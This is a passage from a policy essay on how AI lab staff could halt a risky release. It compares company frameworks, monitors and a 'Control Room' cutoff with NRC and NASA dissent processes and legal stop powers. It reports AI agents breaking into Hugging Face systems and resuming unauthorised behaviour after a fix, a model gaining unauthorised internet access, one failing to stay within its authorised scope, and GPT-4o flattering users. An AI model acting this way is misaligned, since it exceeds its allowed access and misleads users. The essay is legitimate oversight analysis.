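On August 18 OpenAI promised to revise the framework, which Constantin (2026) described as a rewrite in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. No new version appears to have been published by the end of November. The company did update its Model Spec on October 29, but that is a separate document about how its models should behave, as CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* explains. On November 18 it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, an account of its safeguards from training to release. In its coverage of that account, *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports that OpenAI is introducing safety cases and requiring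 stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. An engineer could challenge a specific step in a safety case more easily than a general assurance that the model is safe.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, is more useful to her in one respect. When OpenAI accepts a model's risks, it must document its reasons and foreseeable conditions under which they may no longer hold. If she can show that one of these conditions has been met, a manager will find it hard to call her objection vague.

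This second framework also lists "employee escalation" as one way the company may learn of a safety incident. Staff then assess how severe it is, and response teams look for the root cause and contain the damage if necessary. OpenAI has not published a deadline for any of these steps. The process is also better suited to agents that have already done something wrong than to an upcoming release that might go wrong.

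### Thirty minutes to rule out an alarm

OpenAI's changes in August introduced its closest equivalent to a proper first-stage hold. Automated monitors check training runs and evaluations in which the more capable models use tools. If they flag a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

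This rule rightly sets a deadline and treats doubt as a reason to stop. The *Preparedness Framework* leaves both points open. OpenAI could apply much the same rule to a flag from an employee, although investigating a person's concern about a release would usually take days rather than minutes.

IT之家 reports that OpenAI has also built a "Control Room" that can cut off further model output from a research workload within 35 seconds of an instruction. It is harder to decide who may give that instruction, and whether that includes an engineer who reasonably believes the model is unsafe.

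It is also unclear who at OpenAI would investigate her objection. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic risks in July. OpenAI said the team still existed. Either way, several senior safety staff had left by August, including the head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. A new investigator can learn the technical details fairly quickly, but may find it harder to tell a product chief that Friday's launch won't go ahead.

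### The other four developers

Anthropic had publicly agreed to pause development if it discovered certain capabilities, but Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* notes that the company "dialed back that language" in February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The old pledge never gave staff the power to halt a deployment, because it depended on what a model could do. But an engineer who thought the safeguards were inadequate could point to it and ask why the company was breaking a public promise. Now she may have to argue about how far Anthropic is ahead of its rivals, which a safety tester has no special reason to know.

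Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, staff reported on a model's capabilities and safeguards, and the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" made the decision. Employees could anonymously report suspected breaches to that officer, and the company promised to investigate them, but such a report did not put anything on hold.

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published broadly similar frameworks in 2025. At Google DeepMind, staff prepare a safety case once a model reaches a listed capability level, and a corporate governance body must find that case adequate before general release. At Meta, researchers assess the risk, senior decision-makers review their findings, and development stops if the risk is critical. xAI planned to make named people responsible for particular risks and said it might temporarily shut a system down if it learned of an imminent threat.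 It also mentioned protection for employees who report such threats to government agencies.

None of the five companies' published rules starts a hold when an employee objects, though a capability or a threat can stop work. The anonymous reporting channels that California now requires of large developers don't change this. Some companies may well have better internal rules than they publish, and an engineer would want to see those before deciding whether to speak up.

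### An objection that changed the rule but not the launch

Rosenbacke and colleagues usefully suggest measuring control by how many decisions changed after somebody challenged them. Developers do not seem to publish this number, so the evidence comes from a few episodes, mostly described by the companies themselves.

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI launched an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, although some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a post the company published that May, explains that automated tests had looked good and users in a small trial had liked the new version. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them. The new version flattered people and also encouraged their doubts and anger. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after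 the launch and later admitted that launching had been the wrong call.

In this case, an internal warning did not change the decision. The testers were in the same position as the evaluator who feels uneasy but has no metric. A two-day hold might have given somebody time to ask them what felt off and write a quick test for flattery, though this is easy to say in hindsight. Calling a model "slightly off" is also much weaker than calling it unsafe, and OpenAI did not say whether any tester asked for a delay.

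OpenAI instead changed its launch rule, promising to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, and to act on qualitative evidence even when the numbers look good. This comes close to the reasonable-belief standard. But the new rule covers how the people who approve a launch should weigh a tester's unease, and the tester still can't start a hold.

### Seen in May, understood in July

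There may have been no objection to override before the Hugging Face break-in. The public record shows that OpenAI's engineers noticed the odd traffic in May 2026, but it doesn't show that anyone asked for a halt before the July audit.

The problem was that nobody had a deadline for explaining the traffic. Under the first stage, an engineer could have reported "traffic we can't explain", and an investigator would have had three days to identify it. If the investigator couldn't, the evaluations would have stayed on hold and the question would have gone to the review committee. That might still have failed, since the investigator could have misjudged the traffic as the engineers did.

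A repair can also lead people to believe wrongly that a problem is solved. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that after OpenAI rebuilt one of the affected services, the agents resumed the unauthorised behaviour within days of evaluations restarting. When a problem comes back after a fix, the company should automatically reopen the investigation, preferably with someone other than the person who approved the fix.

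Staff had to notice more themselves because OpenAI's automated monitoring concentrated on the work the company considered riskiest and did not cover every training run or use of a model with tools. OpenAI has since extended the monitoring, which takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. But agents are also doing more of the work. OpenAI estimated that by mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour (Fortune, 2026). If each researcher has to check three agents' work as well as her own, more unusual log entries will go unread.

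### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI's August pause covered far more than one release. For two weeks the company stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful behaviour, on its latest models intended for deployment. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer. OpenAI cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence, from test results and "expert assessments", that Astra might have reached the Critical cyber threshold. The assessments could include warnings from staff, but OpenAI did not say who made them.

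Pressure from staff may have contributed to the pause. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued to Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without one. Dan Shipper, chief executive of Every, told the outlet there was "a lot of real concern internally" among researchers. Both men spoke from outside OpenAI. Even if Freedman was right, a company that pauses because it fears mass resignations is responding to collective pressure, which does little to help an engineer whose colleagues disagree with her.

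The September pause had a clearer cause. On September 20, a model in training gained limited internet access that OpenAI had not authorised. The company then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later acknowledged that this hurt OpenAI competitively. There is no public sign that anyone had objected before the incident.

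GPT-6.1 Astra is more like the engineer's case, because OpenAI held back a release. Reuters reported on September 28, citing the Wall Street Journal, that the company had shelved the model's planned October launch because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Somebody had to decide that these failures were serious and take them to the people who could cancel the launch. The public record doesn't show whether testers had to fight for the cancellation, which would make it a successful internal objection, or whether managers read the results and cancelled the launch themselves, which would make it an ordinary safety check.

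In mid-August, Anthropic said that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios. But in a post of August 31, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it disclosed that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. It had found its own models in other organisations' systems a month earlier, so an incident is the most likely cause of the pause, but the timing alone doesn't show whether staff also pushed for it.

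Anthropic then delayed its next model. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported the delay on November 30, and *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the key passage of the essay. Anthropic put off the first, largest phase of training by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei wrote that the delay "was not due to any safety or security incidents", nor to a credible concern that one had occurred.

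That leaves open who wanted the delay. Safety staff may have argued for it against resistance, or executives may have proposed it without opposition. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, points out that outsiders can't confirm the dates because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule. It still accepts that the company delayed something, since Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its October share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. But companies write prospectuses for investors, who care how long a delay lasts and have less reason to ask which employee wanted it.

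Anthropic also adopted a rule that comes closer to a routine hold. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. The wait starts whether or not anyone objects, so an employee with doubts has two weeks to raise them without having to stop the work herself. Tech Trenches objects that alignment, security and safety work are exempt, and that Anthropic decides what counts as safety work. A laboratory could schedule a similar, perhaps shorter, wait before each release and require an answer to every objection before the wait ends.

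## The second stage: review by a committee the release team does not control

Suppose the investigator confirms by Thursday that the engineer's colleague retrained part of the model over the weekend. The colleague thinks the change was too small to weaken the safeguards. The engineer thinks nobody can know that without repeating two of the tests, which would take a week. They agree about what happened but not about what it means for safety, so checking the files again won't settle the dispute. The case should now go to a review committee.

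Judging by Canada's joint health and safety committees, a review committee would be "joint" if staff chose some of its members, it saw the same evidence as the people who want to release the model, and its finding affected what happens next. Seeing the evidence matters as much as having members chosen by staff, because if the committee sees only a summary of the test results, whoever wrote the summary has largely determined the finding.

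### How much the finding should count

If the committee is only advisory, the head of product can read that it wants the tests repeated and release the model the same day. If its finding stands unless overridden in writing, the release stays on hold until a named executive signs a statement explaining why the company is going ahead without repeating the tests. If the committee has a veto, the company has to repeat the tests or persuade the committee to change its mind.

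An advisory committee leaves the decision with the executives who answer for the whole company, but they can ignore its advice without consequence. A veto would prevent them from ignoring the committee, but it gives the final say to people who may not bear the consequences of a delay. Executives would also have a strong reason to fill the committee with allies or keep cases away from it.

An executive can easily justify an override in writing if she has a good reason, but will find it awkward if she doesn't. Similarly, decision-makers at the US Food and Drug Administration must explain in a memo why they went against a recommendation in an internal dispute, according to *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018). Rosenbacke and colleagues would have the public summary of a decision name whoever overrode a warning. They also worry that responsibility disappears inside committees,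 so the committee should record how each member voted.

A written override seems the best rule for steps the company can undo. For irreversible steps, such as publishing a model's weights, the committee's finding should hold until an outside decision-maker has ruled on it.

### How the Nuclear Regulatory Commission handles dissent

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear plants, has a process called Differing Professional Opinions. Employees and contractors can use it to challenge an official agency position, such as a decision to let a damaged reactor keep running. An NRC directive (2023) details the steps, though the agency has since shortened the deadlines.

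The objector normally has to try to settle the matter with managers before filing a form. On the form, she describes the agency's position, her own view, the likely consequences of rejecting her view, and some alternatives. She rates the issue's urgency, safety significance and complexity as high, medium or low, and may list people she would like on the panel. A programme manager screens the form and may bring her together with the decision-maker to look for a quick solution.

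If they don't find one, the agency sets up a panel, normally of three people. One member comes from the objector's list, if she provided a list. The chair is a senior manager or adviser, normally from a different office than the one handling the case, and can never be her supervisor or her supervisor's supervisor. No panel member should have authority over her. As far as possible, nobody who helped form the disputed position should sit on the panel.

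The panel meets the objector, and together they agree on a short summary of the issues. This makes it harder for the panel to replace her question with a simpler one, though she generally can't add new issues later. Panel members can interview staff, search records and consult outside experts. They are not supposed to consider her qualifications or possible motives.

An objector who wants to stay anonymous can give an unsigned form to a manager, or to the programme manager, who acts as her surrogate and passes messages between her and the panel. One person knows who she is, and the panel can still ask her questions. The agency won't accept completely anonymous objections into this process. It also warns that the surrogate can't guarantee secrecy, partly because the public can request federal records. In a laboratory, if only three people had read the logs, colleagues might easily guess who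 had objected.

The panel's conclusions don't bind anyone. The director of the office that produced the disputed document normally makes the final decision, and so judges whether their own staff made a mistake. Hastings-Woodhouse, who recommends the process as a model for a government AI project, mistakenly writes of appealing the panel's "final decision". In the memorandum *Ad Hoc Review Panel* (Leeds, 2008), the NRC's director of reactor regulation appointed the three people who would review a complaint about how the agency's staff were closing a reactor safety issue.

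The director must explain the decision in enough detail for an independent reader to follow it. An employee then has 15 business days to appeal to the agency's top staff official, or to the commissioners if her office reports to them. Contractors can't appeal. The appeal decision is final, and the objector must carry out any resulting work even if she still disagrees.

### Too slow, and usually too late

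Until March 2026 the NRC aimed to finish a case in 135 business days, or about six months. That allowed 10 days for screening, 10 for an informal settlement, 10 to set up the panel, 75 for its report and 30 for the decision. An appeal could take another 77. Under the directive, managers are to act "as appropriate" if an objection seems to involve immediate danger, but filing an objection doesn't suspend the disputed decision.

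*NRC’s Decision Making* (Lochbaum, 2017) describes a case at the Palo Verde nuclear plant in which one of a reactor's two emergency diesel generators exploded during a test. The licence allowed the reactor to run for ten days without that generator. The owner asked for 21 days and then 62, the NRC agreed, and agency staff filed formal objections. A review lasting 135 business days would have ended more than four months after the 62 days were over.

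The agency's separate "non-concurrence" process, for positions still in draft, is the better model for a laboratory because the engineer wants an answer before the release. Non-concurrence reviews have historically taken 59 business days. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the NRC set a target of 11 to 15 business days for these reviews and cut its target for Differing Professional Opinions from 135 business days to between 11 and 21. Two trial cases of the faster non-concurrence process took an average of 7.5 days.

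The agency expects to save most of this time by ranking issues by safety significance and putting less effort into minor ones. It will also check whether it has answered the same objection before and take reviewers off their other work until they finish the review. Mike King, who runs the agency's staff, said that many past disputes were "not all that safety significant". The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) had likewise argued that the agency must hear differing views without devoting disproportionate resources to them.

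This is a fair point, since a year-long review of a trivial dispute helps nobody. But whoever ranks the objections gains a lot of power over the outcome, because an objection ranked as minor gets a less thorough review. The objector should be able to challenge the ranking, particularly in a laboratory, where people often disagree about how serious a danger is. Two trial cases are also weak evidence of how the new deadlines will work in a hard case.

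### Who uses it, and what happens to them

NRC staff make thousands of decisions a year but use the two formal processes at most about ten times a year. This could mean that they settle most disagreements informally, or that they are afraid to file. Harrison, who reviewed both processes for the agency in 2018, concluded that the number of filings doesn't measure success, because it can rise or fall for good or bad reasons.

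It is harder to find out how often objectors win. Harrison collected more than 400 concerns about the two processes from staff, managers and outsiders. He confirmed the complaints about delay using the agency's tracking systems, but these held no data to test the other concerns, including doubts about the objectivity and quality of reviews. The people he interviewed largely agreed that the agency would keep both processes even if neither ever changed a decision, because it values giving staff a formal answer.

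The evidence on retaliation is mixed. In a 2015 survey, 68% of NRC employees said they could raise any concern without fear of retaliation, and 20% had heard of someone in the past year who met a negative reaction after raising a differing view. These figures come from an internal study discussed in *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (Lochbaum, 2018). The study found that five reports of reprisal "may have occurred" in three years. Five is a lot if most came from employees who used the formal processes, but they may not have.

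In a survey of people who had filed Differing Professional Opinions, every respondent in 2016 reported negative consequences, but Lochbaum admits that there may have been only one, which makes the result nearly useless. Lochbaum, who worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group that often criticises the NRC, concluded that the agency had a "chilled work environment". The study itself, which the agency released in redacted form with NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), was more cautious. It found that fear of reprisal may keep staff from speaking up, but that the data did not conclusively show widespread reprisal.

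Many staff seem unwilling to use these processes, whatever the true rate of retaliation. Surveys cited in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* found that only 15% of the workforce would raise a safety concern as a Differing Professional Opinion, and 53% said their co-workers would not raise one through non-concurrence. These staff work at a safety regulator that offers a surrogate, a written appeal and a ban on reprisal, so a laboratory shouldn't expect much from publishing similar rules.

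### Recording dissent and resolving it

Hastings-Woodhouse notes that government agencies tend to use a process for resolving technical disagreements, not just a channel for recording them.

In a resolution process, someone with the power to change the decision has to answer the objector's reasons while a change is still possible. If the engineer gets a careful reply a month after the release, her company has in practice only recorded her dissent. The NRC's written procedures provide well for an answer from someone with that power, but for years the agency was bad at answering in time, and objections to established positions still don't suspend them.

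A record is still useful. The NRC keeps its case files for 30 years and can publish them if the objector asks. According to Harrison, the Food and Drug Administration got better results in staff surveys after it made differing opinions more visible. If the engineer turns out to be right, a good record also makes it harder for the company to claim that nobody knew.

### What NASA learned from Challenger and Columbia

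On a call on the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, recommended against launching Challenger the next morning. They feared that rubber seals in the boosters would not work properly in the cold. NASA managers challenged the recommendation, Thiokol's managers conferred in private, and the company reversed its position. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people on board died.

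The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that the officials who made the final launch decision didn't know about Thiokol's original recommendation or that its engineers still opposed the launch. The engineers had objected clearly and in time, but managers below the final decision-makers treated the matter as settled.

Seventeen years later, a piece of foam struck Columbia's left wing during launch. NASA engineers tried three times to get images of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers never obtained any. Columbia broke up on its return on February 1, 2003, killing its crew of seven. The investigating board found that managers had in effect required the engineers to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, which they couldn't do without images. One of the engineers, Rodney Rocha, wrote an email calling the decision not to seek images "bordering on irresponsible",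 but didn't send it to the managers.

The Challenger disaster is a reason to send the objector's own words to whoever makes the final decision, instead of letting each manager summarise them, and the Columbia disaster is a reason to let a review committee order a missing test. The engineer's problem resembles Rocha's, since she can't show that the retrained model is unsafe until somebody repeats the two tests.

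NASA now has a formal process for dissent. The two sides write down the facts they agree on, their positions and their recommendations, and send these to the next level of management. The level above that also gets notice of the dispute, which makes it harder for one manager to suppress it. The dissenter can appeal up to the head of the agency. Harrison notes that NASA also separates authority over technical questions from authority over a programme, offers an anonymous option and has an ombudsman.

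NASA's leaders can still override a dissent. In June 2006 the agency's chief engineer and chief safety officer both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery, again because of foam. Michael Griffin, the head of NASA, decided to launch anyway, arguing publicly that if foam damaged the shuttle, the crew could shelter in the space station. The flight's success doesn't prove that he judged the risk correctly, but it was clear who had made the decision and why.

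### The committees AI companies already have

| Body | Who chooses its members | What it sees | Power | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | OpenAI's board, from among the directors | Management briefings on safety tests for major releases | Can delay a release until the company addresses safety concerns | No delay confirmed as of November 2025 |
| Deployment Safety Board (OpenAI and Microsoft, now defunct) | The two companies | Models and features submitted for approval | Approval before release | Approved at least one GPT-4 feature; Microsoft bypassed it for a test in India |
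| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Anthropic at first, then the trustees | Advance notice of certain major company actions | Can elect and remove directors, eventually a majority | Has elected directors, including Jay Kreps in 2024 and Reed Hastings in 2025 |

None of these bodies is joint, because staff choose none of their members.

OpenAI's committee comes closest to what the engineer needs. When it began in May 2024, its members included Sam Altman, the chief executive, who was therefore helping to oversee himself. He left that September, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The committee sits above the Safety Advisory Group. In November 2025 Kolter told the Associated Press that the committee could ask the company to delay releases until it had reduced the risks, but he wouldn't say whether the committee had ever stopped one. The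 committee depends heavily on briefings from the executives whose releases it may delay.

A company may skip an approval its rules require if it can technically release a model without it, as the case of the Deployment Safety Board shows. In June 2024 the New York Times reported a claim by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied using the model, then confirmed that it had run small tests with an early version and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand.

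OpenAI's own directors weren't told either, according to Keach Hagey's 2025 biography of Altman. One found out from an employee who stopped them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting that hadn't covered the matter. Hagey also writes that Altman told directors the safety board had approved three GPT-4 features. When Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the paperwork, she found that the safety board had approved only one.

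A laboratory could prevent much of this by making its release system run only with a code that the committee issues. A partner company with its own copy of the model would need the same code requirement. The committee would also have to tell the board directly whenever somebody bypassed the requirement.

The trustees of Anthropic's trust have no financial stake in the company, so a delay doesn't cost them money. The directors they elect can replace the chief executive, but that takes too long to affect a release planned for Friday, and the trustees can't put a model on hold themselves. Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's safety policy, they were told of a decision to proceed with a more capable model before it took effect, so they had time to object but no power to stop it. A large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the trust's terms without the trustees' consent.

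### Who should sit on the committee

A committee of five could have two staff members, two members chosen by management from outside the release team, and a chair from outside the company whom both sides accept.

Staff should elect their own representatives on the committee, because management would be tempted to appoint people who rarely object. The number of staff representatives also matters. When the NRC reviewed its dissent process in 2001, it appointed four senior managers and one union representative (NRC, 2002), so the managers could outvote the union representative.

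In a laboratory election, most voters may own shares and want the release to go ahead, so they might elect two people who would never vote for a delay. Staff could instead elect a pool of perhaps a dozen people. The objector would pick one of them for her case, and the other would be drawn by lot. She would then have at least one member who is likely to take her seriously. That member may act more like her advocate than a judge, but would have only one vote in five, which limits the harm.

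Members also need to understand the evidence. Candidates for the pool should have worked on training, testing or security, and the committee should be able to hire outside experts, as an NRC panel can. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests using internal auditors as reviewers, and they would suit the management seats well. The test of competence should not be too strict, because the few people who know a model best are usually the ones who built it.

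Equity is a harder problem. If the company barred everyone with shares, hardly any employees could serve. It could instead require members to exchange some of their shares for cash at a fixed price before they join, publish what they still hold, and exclude anyone whose pay depends on the release in question. The outside chair should have no stake in the company or its competitors. Outsiders may be too willing to delay a release, since they lose nothing by it, which is another reason to keep employees on the committee.

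### Votes, deadlines and ties

Suppose each of the five members has a 30% chance of wrongly clearing a faulty model and a 20% chance of wrongly voting to hold a sound one. If they judge independently, the voting rule makes a large difference:

| Votes needed to release | Chance of releasing a faulty model | Chance of holding a sound one |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 16% | 6% |
| 4 of 5 | 3% | 26% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.2% | 67% |

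Unanimity would hold up most good models, so the choice is between the other two rules. The earlier illustration assumed a 5% chance that the objection is right, a $2 billion loss and a cost of $5 million for each day of delay. With those figures, requiring four votes instead of three avoids about $13 million in expected losses, which is worthwhile if a mistaken vote to hold delays the release by less than about 13 days. If the company could withdraw the model quickly, so that only $500 million was at risk, the limit would fall to about three days.

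So a release the company can reverse should need only a simple majority, and an irreversible one should need four votes. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes much the same distinction for the board of a government project. The figures hold only if members judge independently. If shared financial interests raised each member's chance of wrongly clearing a faulty model from 30% to 50%, a committee deciding by simple majority would release it half the time.

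The quorum should be four, including at least one of the staff members. With a lower quorum, management could call a meeting while both staff members were away. If everyone had to attend, one person could block a decision by not showing up, so the company should also appoint deputies to replace anyone who misses a meeting.

Five working days is a reasonable deadline. With the three working days for the internal investigation, the total would be about ten calendar days, just within the 12-day hold that the earlier example justified. The NRC's new targets are longer, but its trial cases suggest that reviewers can work this fast if they have no other duties. The NRC directive warned against letting the schedule drive the review, so the committee should be able to extend the deadline once, for a stated number of days, to wait for a specific test. In the engineer's case, an extension would allow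 the week needed to repeat the two tests.

With five members, a tie can happen only if somebody is absent or excluded. A two-two vote should leave the hold in place, since the committee hasn't found that the model is safe to release. The release team could fairly object that it lost on an even split only because one member was missing. The hold should therefore last only until an outside decision-maker rules, and both sides of the committee should send that decision-maker their reasons by the next working day.

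## The third stage: a decision by someone outside the company

A dispute should go to someone outside the company if the review committee splits two-two over whether to repeat the engineer's tests, or if it votes against publishing a model's weights and an executive wants to go ahead. An American laboratory would have nowhere to send the dispute, because no US official has the job of deciding such cases.

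### How often anyone steps in

Perez tried to measure how often anybody stops an AI system that is doing harm. He used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses, which held 1,480 incidents from 2003 to 2026. He set aside 80 to develop his questions, then had two AI models from rival companies, Claude and Codex, classify the other 1,400 independently. He then removed 187 cases in which AI was incidental to the harm. In 972 of the remaining 1,213, about 80%, nothing stopped the system.

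In the 241 cases that ended in a stop, companies withdrew their own systems 76 times. Government agencies ordered 58 of the stops and courts ordered 41, together about two in five. Platforms and cloud providers cut off 34 systems, and an automatic cutoff worked in only 32 cases.

Perez also asked what was missing when nothing stopped the system. In 340 cases, somebody could have used an existing stop and didn't. In the other 632, a stop was possible but nobody had put it in place. By his count, 506 of those lacked legal authority rather than technology, but for systems that act with little supervision, 30 of 35 cases lacked the technology. Only six of those 30 involved software agents like the ones that broke into Hugging Face. Most of the others involved vehicles and robots.

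The database probably understates how often stops happen, because a stop that prevents harm rarely makes the news. Under Perez's rules, a withdrawal after the harm also doesn't count as a stop. When a security robot ran into a small child at a Silicon Valley mall in 2016, the mall docked its robots within days, but the case is still among the 972.

The two models agreed on what had stopped a system in about 80% of cases, but they agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60%. Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed and changed five. He also classified deepfakes and similar content under a lack of legal authority. Attributing those cases to the technology instead would give a figure smaller than 506.

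Most of the incidents involve harms from systems already in use, such as deepfakes and biased decisions, not disputes over a planned release. The study is therefore fair evidence that authorities rarely act in time, but it can't show how well they would judge the engineer's case.

### What the law allows now

Perez also surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI, a list he says is probably incomplete. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop something: the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two Chinese regulations, two Korean laws and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence. None fully specifies how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when the system may run again.

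| Power | What it allows | Status | Can an employee's objection start a case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, under the AI Act | Ordering a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model | Binding | She can inform the Commission, which decides whether to act |
| Korea's Minister of Science and ICT | Ordering a company to end a breach of its safety duties | Binding | Yes, if she alleges a breach |
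| US federal testing agreements | Testing a model and asking for a delay | Voluntary | No |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Requiring reports of serious incidents | Binding, in New York from January 2027 | No, because neither law provides for a halt |
| White House accord | Recommending controls and audits | Voluntary | No |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Ordering a slowdown or shutdown after an incident | Bill in committee | No, it takes an incident |

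The European Commission has the most direct power over frontier models. It can fine a company that ignores its order up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum fine is €1.2 billion.

An engineer can write to the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, and a panel of independent scientists can send the office a formal alert. But neither step obliges the Commission to act or pauses a release in the meantime. The Commission's remedies also concern a model's availability on the market, so they fit a released model better than one that only staff use.

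The EU also has a voluntary code of practice, whose signatories promise to withhold or withdraw a model if its risks are unacceptable. Each company makes that judgement itself, so the code doesn't give the decision to an outsider.

Korea comes closest to letting an employee start a case. Its minister can investigate when someone reports or complains of a violation, and can then order the company to stop or correct it. But the engineer would have to allege a breach of the law, and the minister can't issue the order until after an investigation. An older Korean law lets the head of any central government agency demand an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people, but Perez doubts that a power shared by so many agency heads would work in a real emergency. In Vietnam, officials can require a company to suspend a system after a serious incident.

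US federal officials mostly have to ask companies to halt a deployment, rather than order them to. OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with the government in August 2024, and Microsoft, Google and xAI had joined them by May 2026. The agreements are voluntary, although a request from the White House carries weight. OpenAI objected when the government asked it to delay GPT-5.6 in June 2026, but it complied. An executive order that month told officials to design another voluntary scheme, under which companies could give the government up to 30 days' early access to a model. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

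California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to report critical safety incidents. These include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. Neither law lets an official interrupt the model during or after such an incident. California's one binding stop is in its law on labelling AI-generated content, which requires a provider to revoke a licence within 96 hours if the licensee has modified the system so that it can no longer label its output.

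Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord of September 29, 2026. The accord recommends four layers of control: internal controls, an internal team, an independent external auditor and a board committee. It has no provision for halting a model.

The engineer may struggle to get a court order. Perez points out that an order depends on a claimant who has suffered or faces an injury and can afford the case, and the engineer mostly fears for strangers. Courts and agencies can also find it hard to check that a company has obeyed. When the Federal Trade Commission ordered the photo-app company Everalbum to delete models it had built with users' faces, the agency relied on the company's sworn statement that it had done so.

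### The kill switch bill

The AI Kill Switch Act would authorize the U.S. Secretary of Homeland Security to order an AI system slowed or shut down after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill in the House on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in.

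Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) gives the main terms. The bill covers systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and earned an operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Companies would have to report incidents within 15 days and keep the ability to shut these systems down. A company that defied an emergency order could face penalties of $20 million a day. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option* notes that companies would also have to preserve forensic records. These would help whoever later had to decide whether to restart a system.

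The bill would not help the engineer. It is triggered by a "loss of control scenario", which HuffPost Greece's *HΠΑ* describes as a model taking a dangerous action that its developer did not intend. She is worried about something that hasn't happened yet, in an unreleased model.

The bill may not cover the Hugging Face break-in, the incident that prompted it. The bill applies only to systems that companies offer to others, and it excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The break-in began during a test that used an unreleased model.

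On November 26 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on January 3, 2027; otherwise someone will have to reintroduce it. Its prospects have improved in some ways. House Democrats have elected Lieu chair of their caucus, and Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, has also said that developers should have a kill switch. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cautions that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

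Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe two other proposals. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is reworking the FRONTIER Act, a bill that deals mainly with transparency, audits and incident reports. The Leadership Now Project, a business group, wants the government to be able to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. Unlike the trigger in Lieu's bill, that power could apply before anything had gone wrong.

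Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, opposes Lieu's bill. He told Reason, in *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), that the government was "very unlikely" to be able to use such a law immediately against a cyber intrusion, and far more likely to use it wrongly. He also fears "a sort of false baseline of safety", with companies meeting the legal minimum instead of competing to be safer. The government's treatment of Anthropic in June suggests he is too pessimistic about speed but has reason to worry about misuse.

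### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which the company gave only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. The public version had filters that diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

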